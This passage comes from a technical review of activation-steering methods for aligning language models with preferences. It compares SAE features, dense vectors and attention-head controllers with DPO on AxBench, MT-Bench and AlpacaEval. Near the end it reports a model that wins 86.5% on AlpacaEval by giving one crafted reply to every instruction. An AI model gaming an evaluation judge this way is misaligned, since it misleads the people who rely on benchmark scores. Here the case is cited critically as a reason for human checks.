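To correct for this, Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the feature that best separated text with the concept from text without it. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Choosing a feature that detects a concept better evidently doesn't make it better at changing what the model writes.

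### Choosing features by their effect

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation based on the difference between features that mainly respond to patterns in the text the model reads and features that mainly change what it writes next. Few features do both. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature at layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Raising it moderately had no useful effect, and raising it a lot made the model write "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". Raising a feature at layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

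Their test for the second kind, the output score, needs no labelled data. It multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores, to find the 20 tokens the feature should promote. It then raises the feature strongly while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and measures how much probability the highest-ranked of those tokens gains. Scores are near zero in the first half of the model and high in the last third. Wedgwood and colleagues used this finding to decide where to place DSPA's output SAE.

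Arad and colleagues reran the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

| SAE steering on AxBench | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |

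The researchers describe the improvement as twofold to threefold, but the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the improvement appeared before they filtered anything. They suggest that the rerun used different instructions or that the judge is unstable.

The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, while LoRA's average covers all 500. In a random sample from all layers, a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The SAE can't help a user who wants one of the missing concepts, but LoRA can learn it from examples. The comparison would be fair if LoRA were scored only on the concepts that passed. The rerun does show that AxBench greatly understated how well the best SAE features perform.

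The output score is also limited for preference alignment because it is higher for features that promote particular words, and a preference for tact or accuracy doesn't correspond to any fixed set of words. DSPA doesn't test its features' effects, so adding an output-score filter would be an easy experiment.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag. These features came close to the LoRA reference on AxBench but scored below prompting.

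This selection also favours the SAE, because the program keeps the topics that the SAE's features match best instead of taking a list from a user. Another part of the explanation is doubtful, because the two papers disagree about how AxBench set the steering strength. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength for each feature and say that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues say that in AxBench they chose it for each concept. If so, the improvement must come from better features and labels, or from tuning on more instructions (15 at a time instead of five).

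Both replies concern single features. To choose a set of features, researchers usually rank them by some statistic and take the top $k$, as DSPA does. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such rankings on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. They kept the top 50 of 100 features, replaced the other 50 with random picks from ranks 50 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of the partly random sets steered better than the original 100.

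The result shows that ranks within that range are a weak guide to usefulness. It doesn't show that random picks are better, because with 32 attempts a few sets would probably come out ahead by luck. Liu, Wang and Zou attribute this to feature splitting, the tendency of SAEs to divide one concept among several similar features, some of which rank high and others low. Their remedy, NIFS, adds features with directions similar to those of the top-ranked ones and gives them less weight. They also compared the SAE methods with a dense mean-difference vector. The figures are success rates in percent, with the lowest and highest of the four SAE rankings.

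| Model and task | Unsteered | Dense vector | SAE, top $k$ | SAE with NIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 68.5–70.0 | 68.6–71.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2 | 45.0 | 45.1–65.6 | 47.3–66.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8 | 67.9 | 72.3–80.8 | 74.5–85.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1 | 60.3 | 58.5–59.8 | 59.5–60.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5 | 42.5 | 44.4–50.0 | 46.4–50.5 |
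| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5 | 70.8 | 71.3–73.8 | 73.3–75.5 |

In five of the six rows, every SAE method beat the dense vector, the opposite of the AxBench ranking. Sets of about a hundred features may work better than single features. But all these methods add the chosen features into one fixed vector before steering begins. The SAE filters noise out of a mean difference, and the model can then run without the SAE. These results are stronger evidence for using an SAE to build a steering vector than for running one at every token, as DSPA does.

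The replies also affect how much labelled data an SAE saves. Neither training an SAE nor computing the output score requires labels, though a user still relies on an automatic label to find the concept. The other selection methods need labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen's method needs at least 50 tagged posts per topic, about as many as the 72 positive examples that AxBench gave its dense methods. At the prices Wu and colleagues quote, all 144 examples for a concept cost less than one cent. The rankings that Liu, Wang and Zou tested need contrasting outputs, and DSPA needs preference triples. A dense vector can use the same data. So an SAE that needs labels to select its features has to make better use of them than a dense vector computed by subtracting activations.

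### Dense vectors from preference triples

BiPO, a single-vector method that Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is one of two dense methods that use preference triples directly. YaPO uses BiPO's loss, but BiPO often beat it on written answers.

The other method, PaLRS, involves no training. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, take 100 triples and run the model on each answer without its question. They record the activations at the template tokens that follow the answer and compute the mean difference at each of these token positions in every layer.

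The method keeps whichever of these candidates has the largest inner product with the average activation on chosen answers. It rescales that vector to the length of the average activation and adds $\alpha$ times the result at every token. The values of $\alpha$ ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so the added vector was 20% to 80% as long as the average activation.

The triples came from datasets in which the chosen answer has better mathematics or code. La Cava and Tagarelli computed one vector for each subject and measured the share of correct answers on GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

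| Model | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, steered | HumanEval, unsteered | HumanEval, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

On GSM8K, PaLRS tied with SimPO on the smallest model and beat both DPO and SimPO on the other four, by a relative 2% to 29%. On HumanEval, it beat SimPO on four models and tied on Llama 8B. Making the mathematics vector for Llama 8B took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO. La Cava and Tagarelli conclude that PaLRS is consistently better than DPO and SimPO.

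The DPO runs were too short to support that conclusion. La Cava and Tagarelli trained on 100 triples for three epochs with a batch size of 32, 1,000 triples for two epochs with a batch size of 128, and 10,000 triples for one epoch with a batch size of 256. These runs updated the weights roughly 9, 16 and 39 times. The learning rate was still warming up for 5, 10 and 20 of those updates, and it never exceeded $9\times10^{-7}$. A model trained this little stays very close to where it started, so the comparison is mostly with the model before DPO.

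For each model and subject, La Cava and Tagarelli report PaLRS's results with the best random seed (which determines the 100 triples), token position, layer and strength $\alpha$ from a grid search. They don't mention a separate validation set. If they searched on the benchmark, some of the gains in the table are due to luck. They recommend tuning $\alpha$ on held-out triples in future.

Four of the five models had also gone through preference training before the experiment (RLHF for the Llama models and DPO for OLMo). The experiment therefore tests whether a vector can add something to preference training, not whether it can replace it.

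The argument for using one vector also has a gap. La Cava and Tagarelli observe that chosen and rejected activations often have low cosine similarity, and infer that the differences between them mostly point the same way. But suppose one triple has the activations (1, 0) for the chosen answer and (0, 1) for the rejected one, and another triple has the reverse. Both pairs have a cosine similarity of zero, yet their differences, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), cancel exactly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes the point that steering depends on how well the differences agree with one another, and links low agreement to unreliable steering. Differences from triples about mathematics alone are more likely to agree than those from the mixed requests in UltraFeedback, which may be why PaLRS works where a broad preference vector would not.

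### Small controllers at chosen attention heads

A newer method adapts its edits to the context without an SAE. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a model can often already produce the preferred answer, but some of its components make that answer less likely. To find these components, the researchers set the output of one component to zero and measure how much the model's preference for the wanted answer changes. In Llama-3-8B, they tested all 32 attention layers on 300 questions for which a supplied text contradicts what the model has learned. On 283 of the questions, at least one layer clearly raised the model's preference for the answer in the text while another clearly lowered it.

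CAST selects a few attention heads (units that carry information between tokens) and edits their outputs. The edit is either a constant vector for each head or a low-rank function of the head's current output. The edits are trained with a DPO-style loss that uses the unedited model as the reference, and they have between 256 and 16,384 parameters in total. The smallest version edits four heads of GPT-2-large, with 64 parameters for each head. By comparison, FSRL's adapter for Gemma-2-2B has 151 million parameters.

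The table's first four columns give the percentage of conflict questions on which the output contains the right answer, or contains only the right answer. The last two give the percentage of summaries that a judge preferred to human-written ones. LION is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, contains | Llama-3-8B, exact | Qwen2-7B, contains | Qwen2-7B, exact | GPT-J-6B, summaries | LION, summaries |
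|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4 | 3.7 | 39.3 | 0.2 | 44.4 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 88.9 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 3.9 | 62.1 | 84.7 |
| BiPO | 82.0 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 51.9 | 78.0 |
| LoReFT | 83.0 | 52.1 | 89.9 | 77.3 | 47.1 | 67.5 |
| CAST, all tokens | 81.9 | 0.0 | 83.0 | 16.3 | 61.7 | 79.1 |
| CAST, prompt only | 82.5 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 25.0 | 52.8 | 82.8 |

On summaries, the better version of CAST came within 2 points of DPO on both models, a difference within sampling error for 512 test inputs per model. BiPO scored 10 points below DPO on GPT-J and nearly 7 below on LION. A single vector was thus competitive when the task was to extract an answer from a text, and weaker when the task was to choose the content of several sentences, which is closer to open-ended assistance.

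These comparisons need some caution. For DPO, Zhang, Guo and colleagues used existing public checkpoints, and they state that they did not match training data or compute across methods. The table can therefore show that a small controller scores about as well as a DPO-trained model, but not that it makes better use of the same triples. The exact-match columns also favor brevity, since an answer with one extra word counts as wrong. That probably explains some of the huge differences in those columns, including the score of zero for a version of CAST that gave the right answer 82% of the time. CAST did better on GPT-J when it edited all tokens and on LION when it edited only the prompt, so a user would need validation data to choose between the two versions.

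Steering without an SAE still requires choosing which components to steer. When Zhang, Guo and colleagues applied CAST to randomly chosen heads of GPT-J, the model's summaries won between 45.2% and 50.7% of comparisons, against 54.6% with the heads their test selected. On the conflict questions with Llama-3-8B, however, choosing heads with ITI, an older method, worked better than using their test (85.6% against 78.6%). Their test directly measures a component's effect on the preference, much as Arad and colleagues test a feature's effect on the next token, and it requires preference triples.

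CAST also improved some models that DPO had already trained. The best combination raised the summary score from 62.1% to 68.6% on GPT-J and from 84.7% to 87.0% on LION. As with PaLRS, some of the most favourable results come from steering models that have already had preference training.

### Does DPO itself act like a steering vector?

A theoretical argument would explain why a single vector might be enough. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, set it out, and credit it to Raina and colleagues. A language model scores each possible next token $y$ by the inner product of its final activation $\mathbf{h}$ with a fixed vector $\mathbf{e}_y$ for that token. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

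$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbf{e}_y\cdot\mathbf{h} - \log\sum_{w} e^{\,\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{h}}.$$

The sum over the vocabulary is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare a preferred token with a rejected one:

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = (\mathbf{e}_{y^+} - \mathbf{e}_{y^-})\cdot\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}.$$

DPO increases this gap, and the most direct way to do so is to move $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{v}$. Suppose $\mathbf{h}$ is (1, 2), the preferred token's vector is (0.5, 0.3) and the rejected token's is (0.2, 0.6). Then $\mathbf{v}$ is (0.3, −0.3) and the gap is −0.3, so the preferred token is 0.74 times as likely as the rejected one. Adding $2\mathbf{v}$ moves the activation to (1.6, 1.4) without changing any weights. This raises the gap to 0.06, which makes the preferred token slightly more likely than the rejected one.

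The equation is exact for one pair of tokens, but different pairs can give different directions. The direction for a triple that prefers "Sorry" to "Sure" need not match the direction for one that prefers "Paris" to "London". The claim that DPO moves all activations along roughly the same direction therefore needs a further approximation, which Raina and colleagues supply and which holds only for small changes. For whole answers, the equation applies only at the first token where the chosen and rejected answers differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts from two different activations, and a difference between two token vectors no longer describes the gap between the answers.

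The measurements by Zhang, Guo and colleagues also fit badly with a single constant shift. They measured the effect of each attention layer in Llama-3-8B before and after DPO by taking the gap between two token scores with the layer intact and subtracting the gap with the layer's output set to zero. A constant shift of the final activation would add the same amount to both gaps, leaving the effect unchanged. But the effects changed by 1.00 on average, and 8 of the 32 layers switched between pushing the model toward the wanted answer and pushing it away. DPO had changed how the layers respond to the input, which a fixed vector added at the end of the model can't do.

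Jafari and colleagues tested how closely the effect of preference training resembles adding a fixed vector to the activations. They used DPO to train low-rank changes to the attention weights, on triples in which the preferred answer expresses a given concept. They compared the shift in activations with the mean-difference vector for the same concept, over 150 concepts and six models. The two agreed best for changes that affect the whole text in the same way, such as its language or output format, and less well for changes in how an argument is framed or how a discussion develops. A poor match with the mean difference doesn't rule out some other fixed direction, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, but one would expect this pattern if context matters more for framing an argument or developing a discussion.

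On AxBench, the same trained weights scored 1.52 on Gemma-2-9B for concepts that were not in their training data, while a prompt scored 1.24. The strongest result in that test came from changing weights with a preference loss, without a dense or sparse steering vector.

On UltraFeedback, a dense vector lowered the preference loss far less than FSRL's adapter did, even though the adapter relied mostly on formatting features and a dense vector should capture much of what a dataset prefers if those preferences are mostly about format. However, the adapter gave garbled answers, so it is doubtful that its lower loss makes it the better method.

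## Whether steered models answer as well as preference-trained ones

Ferrao and colleagues found with their adapter that a low preference loss doesn't guarantee good answers. Testing whether steering can replace preference training therefore requires having the models write their own answers. The most direct test of this kind is Wedgwood and colleagues' evaluation of DSPA.

For each of their three fine-tuned models, the researchers used UltraFeedback triples both to train a DPO version and to build DSPA's map. They also tried three simpler alternatives: a written prompt, static SAE steering, and a dense method that moves the activation along 16 directions at DSPA's output layer. GPT-4o judged the MT-Bench answers, and a Llama-based model judged the AlpacaEval answers. Each figure averages three rounds of generated answers.

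| Method | MT-Bench, Gemma-2-2B | MT-Bench, Gemma-2-9B | MT-Bench, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-2B | AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 17.54 | 21.12 | 13.47 |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 | 19.30 | 20.00 | 17.83 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 | 15.82 | 17.39 | 24.60 |
| Dense directions | 4.32 | 4.36 | 4.48 | 16.94 | 18.88 | 12.95 |
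| Static SAE steering | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 | 9.33 | 13.56 | 8.58 |
| Prompt | 3.84 | 4.60 | 3.88 | 15.28 | 22.51 | 11.74 |

DSPA and DPO tie on MT-Bench, where their scores differ by 0.03 points on both Gemma models. If the gap between two methods on a single question has a standard deviation of about 2 points, the average gap over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.22. DSPA's gains of 0.48 to 0.74 points over the base model are two to three times that size and probably real.

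The AlpacaEval results are harder to interpret. A win rate near 20% on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, so DSPA's gain of 1.8 points on Gemma-2-2B and its loss of 1.1 points on Gemma-2-9B could both be due to chance. Its gain of 4.4 points on Qwen3-8B is more convincing, but DPO gained 11.1 points on that model. DSPA achieved about half of DPO's improvement there on MT-Bench and about two fifths on AlpacaEval.

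The prompt, which needs no triples or SAE, gave Gemma-2-9B its best AlpacaEval score. But it lowered both the AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores of the other two models, so it is not a dependable substitute either. The dense directions nearly matched DSPA's MT-Bench score on Gemma-2-2B but scored well below DSPA on the larger models.

### How good was the DPO baseline?

DPO lowered the AlpacaEval scores of both Gemma models, by 1.7 points on the smaller one and 3.7 on the larger. Wedgwood and colleagues ran DPO for one epoch with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ on all three models, with little of the tuning they gave DSPA on the two Gemmas.

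Yin and colleagues trained the same two Gemma models in a similar way, so their results provide an indirect check. FPO's corrected win rates were 54.7% against the fine-tuned 2B model and 51.7% against the DPO-trained one. If these rates combine as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, the DPO-trained 2B model would beat the fine-tuned one about 53% of the time. The same calculation for the 9B model gives about 50%. DPO may therefore add little on this benchmark for these models, but it shouldn't make them clearly worse.

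Results from other DPO runs depend heavily on the data and settings. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback won 59.8% of comparisons with its fine-tuned starting point, but only 43.9% when trained on HH-RLHF. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports a best win rate of 64.5% for Llama3-8B trained with DPO, against the model before training. That run used $\beta = 0.01$, a tenth of the value in the DSPA experiments, which lets a model move further from its starting point. Its higher win rate came with lower scores on standard multiple-choice tests than the paper's proposed method achieved.

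In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) drew no conclusions about two of their baselines, SPPO and an online version of DPO, because both finished below the base model after a search over learning rates alone. Applying the same rule here would exclude the two AlpacaEval results in which DSPA beats DPO, leaving two ties on MT-Bench and two clear wins for DPO on Qwen3-8B. DPO may have won those two partly because DSPA's layers were not tuned on that model.

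One epoch of DPO on a fixed dataset is also far from the strongest preference training available. Tsai and colleagues studied Direct Nash Optimization. In each of three rounds, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, GPT-4o adds its own and rates them all, and the model trains with DPO's loss on pairs whose ratings differ widely. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

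These gains may be inflated, since GPT-4o was both teacher and judge and each result comes from a single run. But 62% and 82% of the gains remained when larger Llama and Mistral models were the teachers, so the judge's bias toward its own style is unlikely to explain most of them. DSPA's largest AlpacaEval gain was 4.4 points. The two sets of gains aren't directly comparable because the judges and opponents differ, but matching one lightly tuned DPO run is a modest standard.

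### Which answers improved

Wedgwood and colleagues give the MT-Bench scores by category for the two Gemma models. Subtracting the base model's scores shows where each method gained.

| Change from the base model | DSPA, 2B | DPO, 2B | DSPA, 9B | DPO, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −0.10 | +0.80 | +0.22 | −0.03 |
| Extraction | −0.60 | +0.58 | +1.15 | +2.22 |
| Humanities | +0.02 | +0.77 | +0.92 | −0.19 |
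| Maths | +0.20 | −0.20 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Reasoning | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.32 | +0.45 |
| Roleplay | +2.55 | +0.90 | +0.43 | −0.02 |
| STEM | −0.20 | −0.27 | +0.62 | +0.12 |
| Writing | +1.88 | +0.92 | +0.43 | +1.58 |

On Gemma-2-2B, DSPA's entire gain over the base model comes from roleplay and writing. Over the other six categories, DSPA averages 3.74, slightly below the base model's 3.84, while DPO averages 4.14. Although DSPA and DPO tie in overall score, the steered model is better at playing a character and writing an email, while the DPO-trained model is better at coding and extracting facts from a text.

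The pattern changes on Gemma-2-9B, where DSPA improves every category, while extraction and writing account for 86% of DPO's gain. Ten questions per category are too few to say much about the smaller differences. The 9B category scores average 4.95 for DSPA and 4.94 for DPO, but the main results report 5.02 and 5.05. These discrepancies are larger than the difference between the two methods in either set of scores.

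Wedgwood and colleagues think DSPA does well at roleplay because it edits features for style and tone. One of their examples suggests how such edits could raise a writing score. Asked for a travel blog about Hawaii, the unsteered model began describing what it would write ("I would start by briefly summarizing my trip"), while the steered model introduced a draft and wrote it. They picked the excerpt by hand, so we can't tell from it how common this is. But if removing some conversational padding makes a model do the task instead of talking about it, the higher score reflects a better answer as well as a different style.

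It also suggests that some of the improvement depends on how well the models performed at the start. The base models scored only about 4 out of 10, which left room for simple improvements in manner. A model that already writes the blog post when asked would have less to gain from this change.

### What the judges may have missed

Wedgwood and colleagues list preferences for length and style among the known biases of their judges. They also associate the features DSPA edits most often with more concise, direct answers and fewer caveats. If the edits do shorten answers, a judge's preference for length would count against DSPA.

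Their measurements don't fit that description well. They ablated single features in Gemma-2-9B and scored how the answers changed on several style scales, where positive numbers meant more concise, direct or certain. Ablating the feature with the largest effect changed concision by −0.106, so the answers became slightly wordier. Ablating each of the five features they report made answers more diplomatic and more hedged. These measurements cover one feature at a time, while DSPA edits up to 16, so they can't show whether length bias favours DSPA or DPO in the comparison.

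A judge may also favour a model trained on data produced by the judge's own model family. Tsai and colleagues cite an average advantage of about 24% when the same model produced the training data and judged the results, and 3–9% when two models from the same family did. GPT-4 chose the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, and GPT-4o scored MT-Bench. This bias might help explain why DPO raised the Gemma models' MT-Bench scores but lowered their win rates with a Llama-based judge, although it raised both on Qwen3-8B. DSPA uses the same GPT-4 preferences, so the bias could raise its MT-Bench scores too.

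Another experiment makes that explanation less likely for DSPA. Wedgwood and colleagues rebuilt the map from 1,000 preference pairs in PRISM and from 1,000 in Chatbot Arena, two datasets of human choices. GPT-OSS-120B, the cheaper judge from their design experiments, scored the answers.

| Source of the preferences | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 2.97 | 3.48 |
| PRISM | 2.90 | 3.55 |
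| Chatbot Arena | 2.85 | 3.43 |

All three maps improved on the base model by similar amounts, so DSPA doesn't need GPT-4's preferences to work. But a language model gave the scores, and no people rated the answers of the steered or DPO-trained models.

Human ratings would be most useful where the two methods are close, because that is where model judges agree with people least. Researchers would need only about 1,100 independent votes on pairs of answers to distinguish a true preference of 53% from an even split by two standard errors, with voters unaware of which method produced which answer. Counting the votes separately for writing and for questions with checkable answers would also show whether people see the trade-off that appears on Gemma-2-2B.

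A model can score high on AlpacaEval without giving good answers. Tsai and colleagues cite one that gives the same specially crafted reply to every instruction and reaches a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Neither DSPA nor DPO attacks the judge in this way, and both score far lower. But the comparison between them relies on the same kind of judge that the trick exploits, which is a good reason to have people check the results.

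### Does choosing features for each prompt do the work?

Static SAE steering scored below the base model on both benchmarks for all three models, which is evidence that DSPA benefits from choosing features for each prompt.

But the static method also used a strength of 0.5, while DSPA used 0.2, and too much strength can cause this kind of damage. In *PIVOT* (2026), which steers a tutoring model with learned vectors, relevance and fluency stayed high at small and moderate strengths and fell sharply beyond them. DSPA's design experiments showed the same risk when the program augmented features, while ablation alone was fairly insensitive to strength. The difference in strength may therefore explain little of the static method's failure if that method only ablated features, but it could explain most of it if the method also augmented them.

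The edits DSPA made are another reason for doubt. On Gemma-2-9B, every feature it ablated on MT-Bench's first-turn questions came from the same pool of 83. The ablated features can still differ a good deal between prompts, but most of the 50 that Wedgwood and colleagues describe concern things like polite openings and connecting phrases. It isn't obvious that a coding question and a request for travel advice need different ones removed. DSPA also edits a feature only where it is active, so even a fixed list of features would lead to different edits in different answers.

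An appendix to the DSPA paper contains a weak test of this. Wedgwood and colleagues tried de-mixing, which corrects for gates that open together and should make each list more specific to its prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the score fell from 2.97 to 2.85 on Gemma-2-2B and from 3.48 to 3.39 on Gemma-2-9B. Simplified whitening, which corrects only for how much each feature varies, gave 2.86 and 3.17 on the same two models, and combining the two corrections gave 2.86 and 3.46.

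De-mixing led to only small drops, though one might expect it to help if most of the gain came from matching features to the prompt. It may have failed because it assumes that preferences add up gate by gate, and another check in the appendix found only weak support for that assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the result is weak evidence about the value of prompt-specific lists.

Work on other steering methods suggests that adapting the edit to the input helps a little, but choosing which activations to edit matters more. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) tested AUSteer, which scales selected activations in Gemma-2-9B, on commonsense and maths questions. Its average accuracy was 83.96%. Choosing the activations at random lowered accuracy by 4.88 points, compared with 1.91 for replacing the adaptive edit with a fixed vector and 0.92 for using one strength for all the selected activations.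 These questions have definite answers, so the relative sizes of these drops could be different for open-ended writing.

A fair test of DSPA would change only the list of features. Researchers could compare the published method with a fixed-list version, which always ablates the 16 features with the lowest average scores in the map, and a shuffled version, which gives each prompt another prompt's list. All three would use the same SAE, layer and rule for editing active features. The steering strength would need to be tuned separately for each, on questions outside the benchmark.

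The shuffled version would be the most informative because it would select each feature as often as DSPA does across the benchmark and break only the link between list and prompt. If it scored as well as DSPA, the benefit would come from the shared pool of features, and the input SAE and the large map would be unnecessary. A clearly lower score would show that the lookup helps.

Other researchers already use designs like this. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares a context-dependent strength with a fixed one, using the same steering vectors for both and a grid search to find the best fixed strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) applies the same intervention protocol to SAE directions and other steering vectors, with a separate range of strengths for each method.

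### Steering towards one person's preferences

UltraFeedback combines many kinds of preference into a single standard for a better answer. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested whether feature edits could tailor an assistant to a particular user. They took 200 prompts from PersonalLLM, a personalization dataset, and kept 40 for testing. On the other 160, they ablated Gemma-2-9B's features one at a time and measured the effect on eight style scales, such as concision, friendliness and structure. For each imaginary user, or persona, they then ablated either the five features whose removal had the largest estimated benefit or every feature whose removal had a positive estimated benefit.

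Unlike DSPA, the program chooses features by the measured effect of removing them rather than by how often they appear in preferred answers, and it keeps the same set for a persona whatever the prompt.

The other methods added text before the prompt, either a short description of the user's tastes or a set of example answers that suited the persona. The table shows average scores from a fixed rubric that combined the eight scales according to each persona's preferences.

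| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.400 |
| All helpful features ablated | 2.431 |
| Five features ablated | 2.539 |
| Description of the user | 2.573 |
| Five examples | 2.875 |
| Five examples, five features ablated | 2.888 |
| Five examples, all helpful features ablated | 3.173 |

Five examples improved the score by 0.475, more than three times as much as the better of the two edits. The rubric should have favoured steering, because the same eight scales guided the choice of features.

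The highest score came from combining examples with the broader edit. Oddly, that edit added only 0.031 on its own but 0.298 with the examples, while the five-feature edit added 0.139 on its own and only 0.013 with them. The examples may have changed which features were active, but with 40 test prompts, the pattern could also plausibly be due to chance. The combined result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

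Ten reward models released with PersonalLLM ranked the methods similarly. On their standardised scale, where higher is better, five examples scored −1.853, a single good example −1.973, the best version of steering −2.061, and a brief description of the user −2.239. On the rubric, a fixed set of ablations also scored better than the base model, so static steering's poor results in the main comparison don't show that every fixed set of feature edits is harmful.

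### Newer comparisons

DSPA does not appear to have been independently replicated. Newer work tests related methods, and its results support steering in general more than steering with SAE features. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), Qwen3 models without instruction training matched their Instruct versions on most benchmarks when a method that used no SAE steered only 20–40% of the tokens. This is a harder comparison than DSPA faced, because the Instruct versions have had much more training than a single run of DPO. Steering more tokens brought no further benefit and could make the answers worse. That supports DSPA's policy of leaving many tokens unsteered, though it doesn't test DSPA's use of SAE features.

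*Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains activation edits to imitate the effect of a prompt, reports newer results on AxBench, the benchmark for inserting named concepts. At layer 20 of both Gemma models, its best version beat prompting and several variants of LoRA, though on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction. In separate tests, models followed instructions more accurately with steering and a prompt than with the prompt alone, though certain models became somewhat less coherent. The best score in the personalization experiment also came from adding steering to text in the prompt.

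*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) says that steering with SAEs is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings. DSPA's lead over dense directions on the two larger models may be an exception. But the dense method's strength was fixed at 0.5 and, like DPO, it might have performed better with better tuning.

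## How much data and compute are saved

Preference training needs labels as well as computing time, and the labels can cost more. If a person takes three minutes to compare two answers, labelling 61,000 triples, about the number that Wedgwood and colleagues had from UltraFeedback, would take 3,050 hours, while labelling 250 would take 12.5. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, but a hospital or bank that wants to follow its own users' preferences has no ready-made dataset of them to download. A method that works with 250 triples would be useful to such an organisation even if it saved no computing time.

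### Results with 250 triples

Wedgwood and colleagues drew 250 triples from UltraFeedback, rebuilt DSPA's map from them, and gave the same 250 to DPO, the dense directions and RAHF-SCIT. Of these three, only RAHF-SCIT was not in the full-data comparison. It computes steering vectors and then trains a small add-on to the model's weights to reproduce their effect.

| Method | MT-Bench, Gemma-2-2B | MT-Bench, Gemma-2-9B | MT-Bench, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-2B | AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B |
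|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no triples | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 17.54 | 21.12 | 13.47 |
| DSPA | 3.95 | 4.82 | 4.69 | 16.81 | 21.27 | 18.20 |
| DPO | 3.91 | 4.10 | 4.34 | 15.42 | 16.52 | 16.84 |
| Dense directions | 3.97 | 4.47 | 4.51 | 15.80 | 20.62 | 14.34 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 3.71 | 4.63 | 4.52 | 19.13 | 22.64 | 23.48 |

With restricted data, DSPA kept 68% of its full-data gain on MT-Bench on Gemma-2-9B and 77% on Qwen3-8B, the two larger models. The remaining gains of 0.43 and 0.57 points are about 2 and 2.6 times the rough standard error of 0.22, so they are probably real. On Gemma-2-2B, DSPA kept only 8% of its gain and scored 3.95, almost the same as the base model. On this smallest model, DSPA is robust under restricted data, as the abstract claims, only in the sense that the answers did not get worse.

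DPO lost more. On Gemma-2-9B it finished below the base model on both benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval drop of 4.6 points is too large to attribute to chance. On Qwen3-8B it kept 0.22 of its full-data gain of 1.40 points on MT-Bench. But Wedgwood and colleagues list only one epoch for DPO, compared with 64 for the first stage of RAHF-SCIT. With a batch size of 32, for example, one pass over 250 triples makes only eight weight updates. Several passes would have taken very little compute, and without them it is hard to tell whether DPO needs more triples or just more training on the ones it has.

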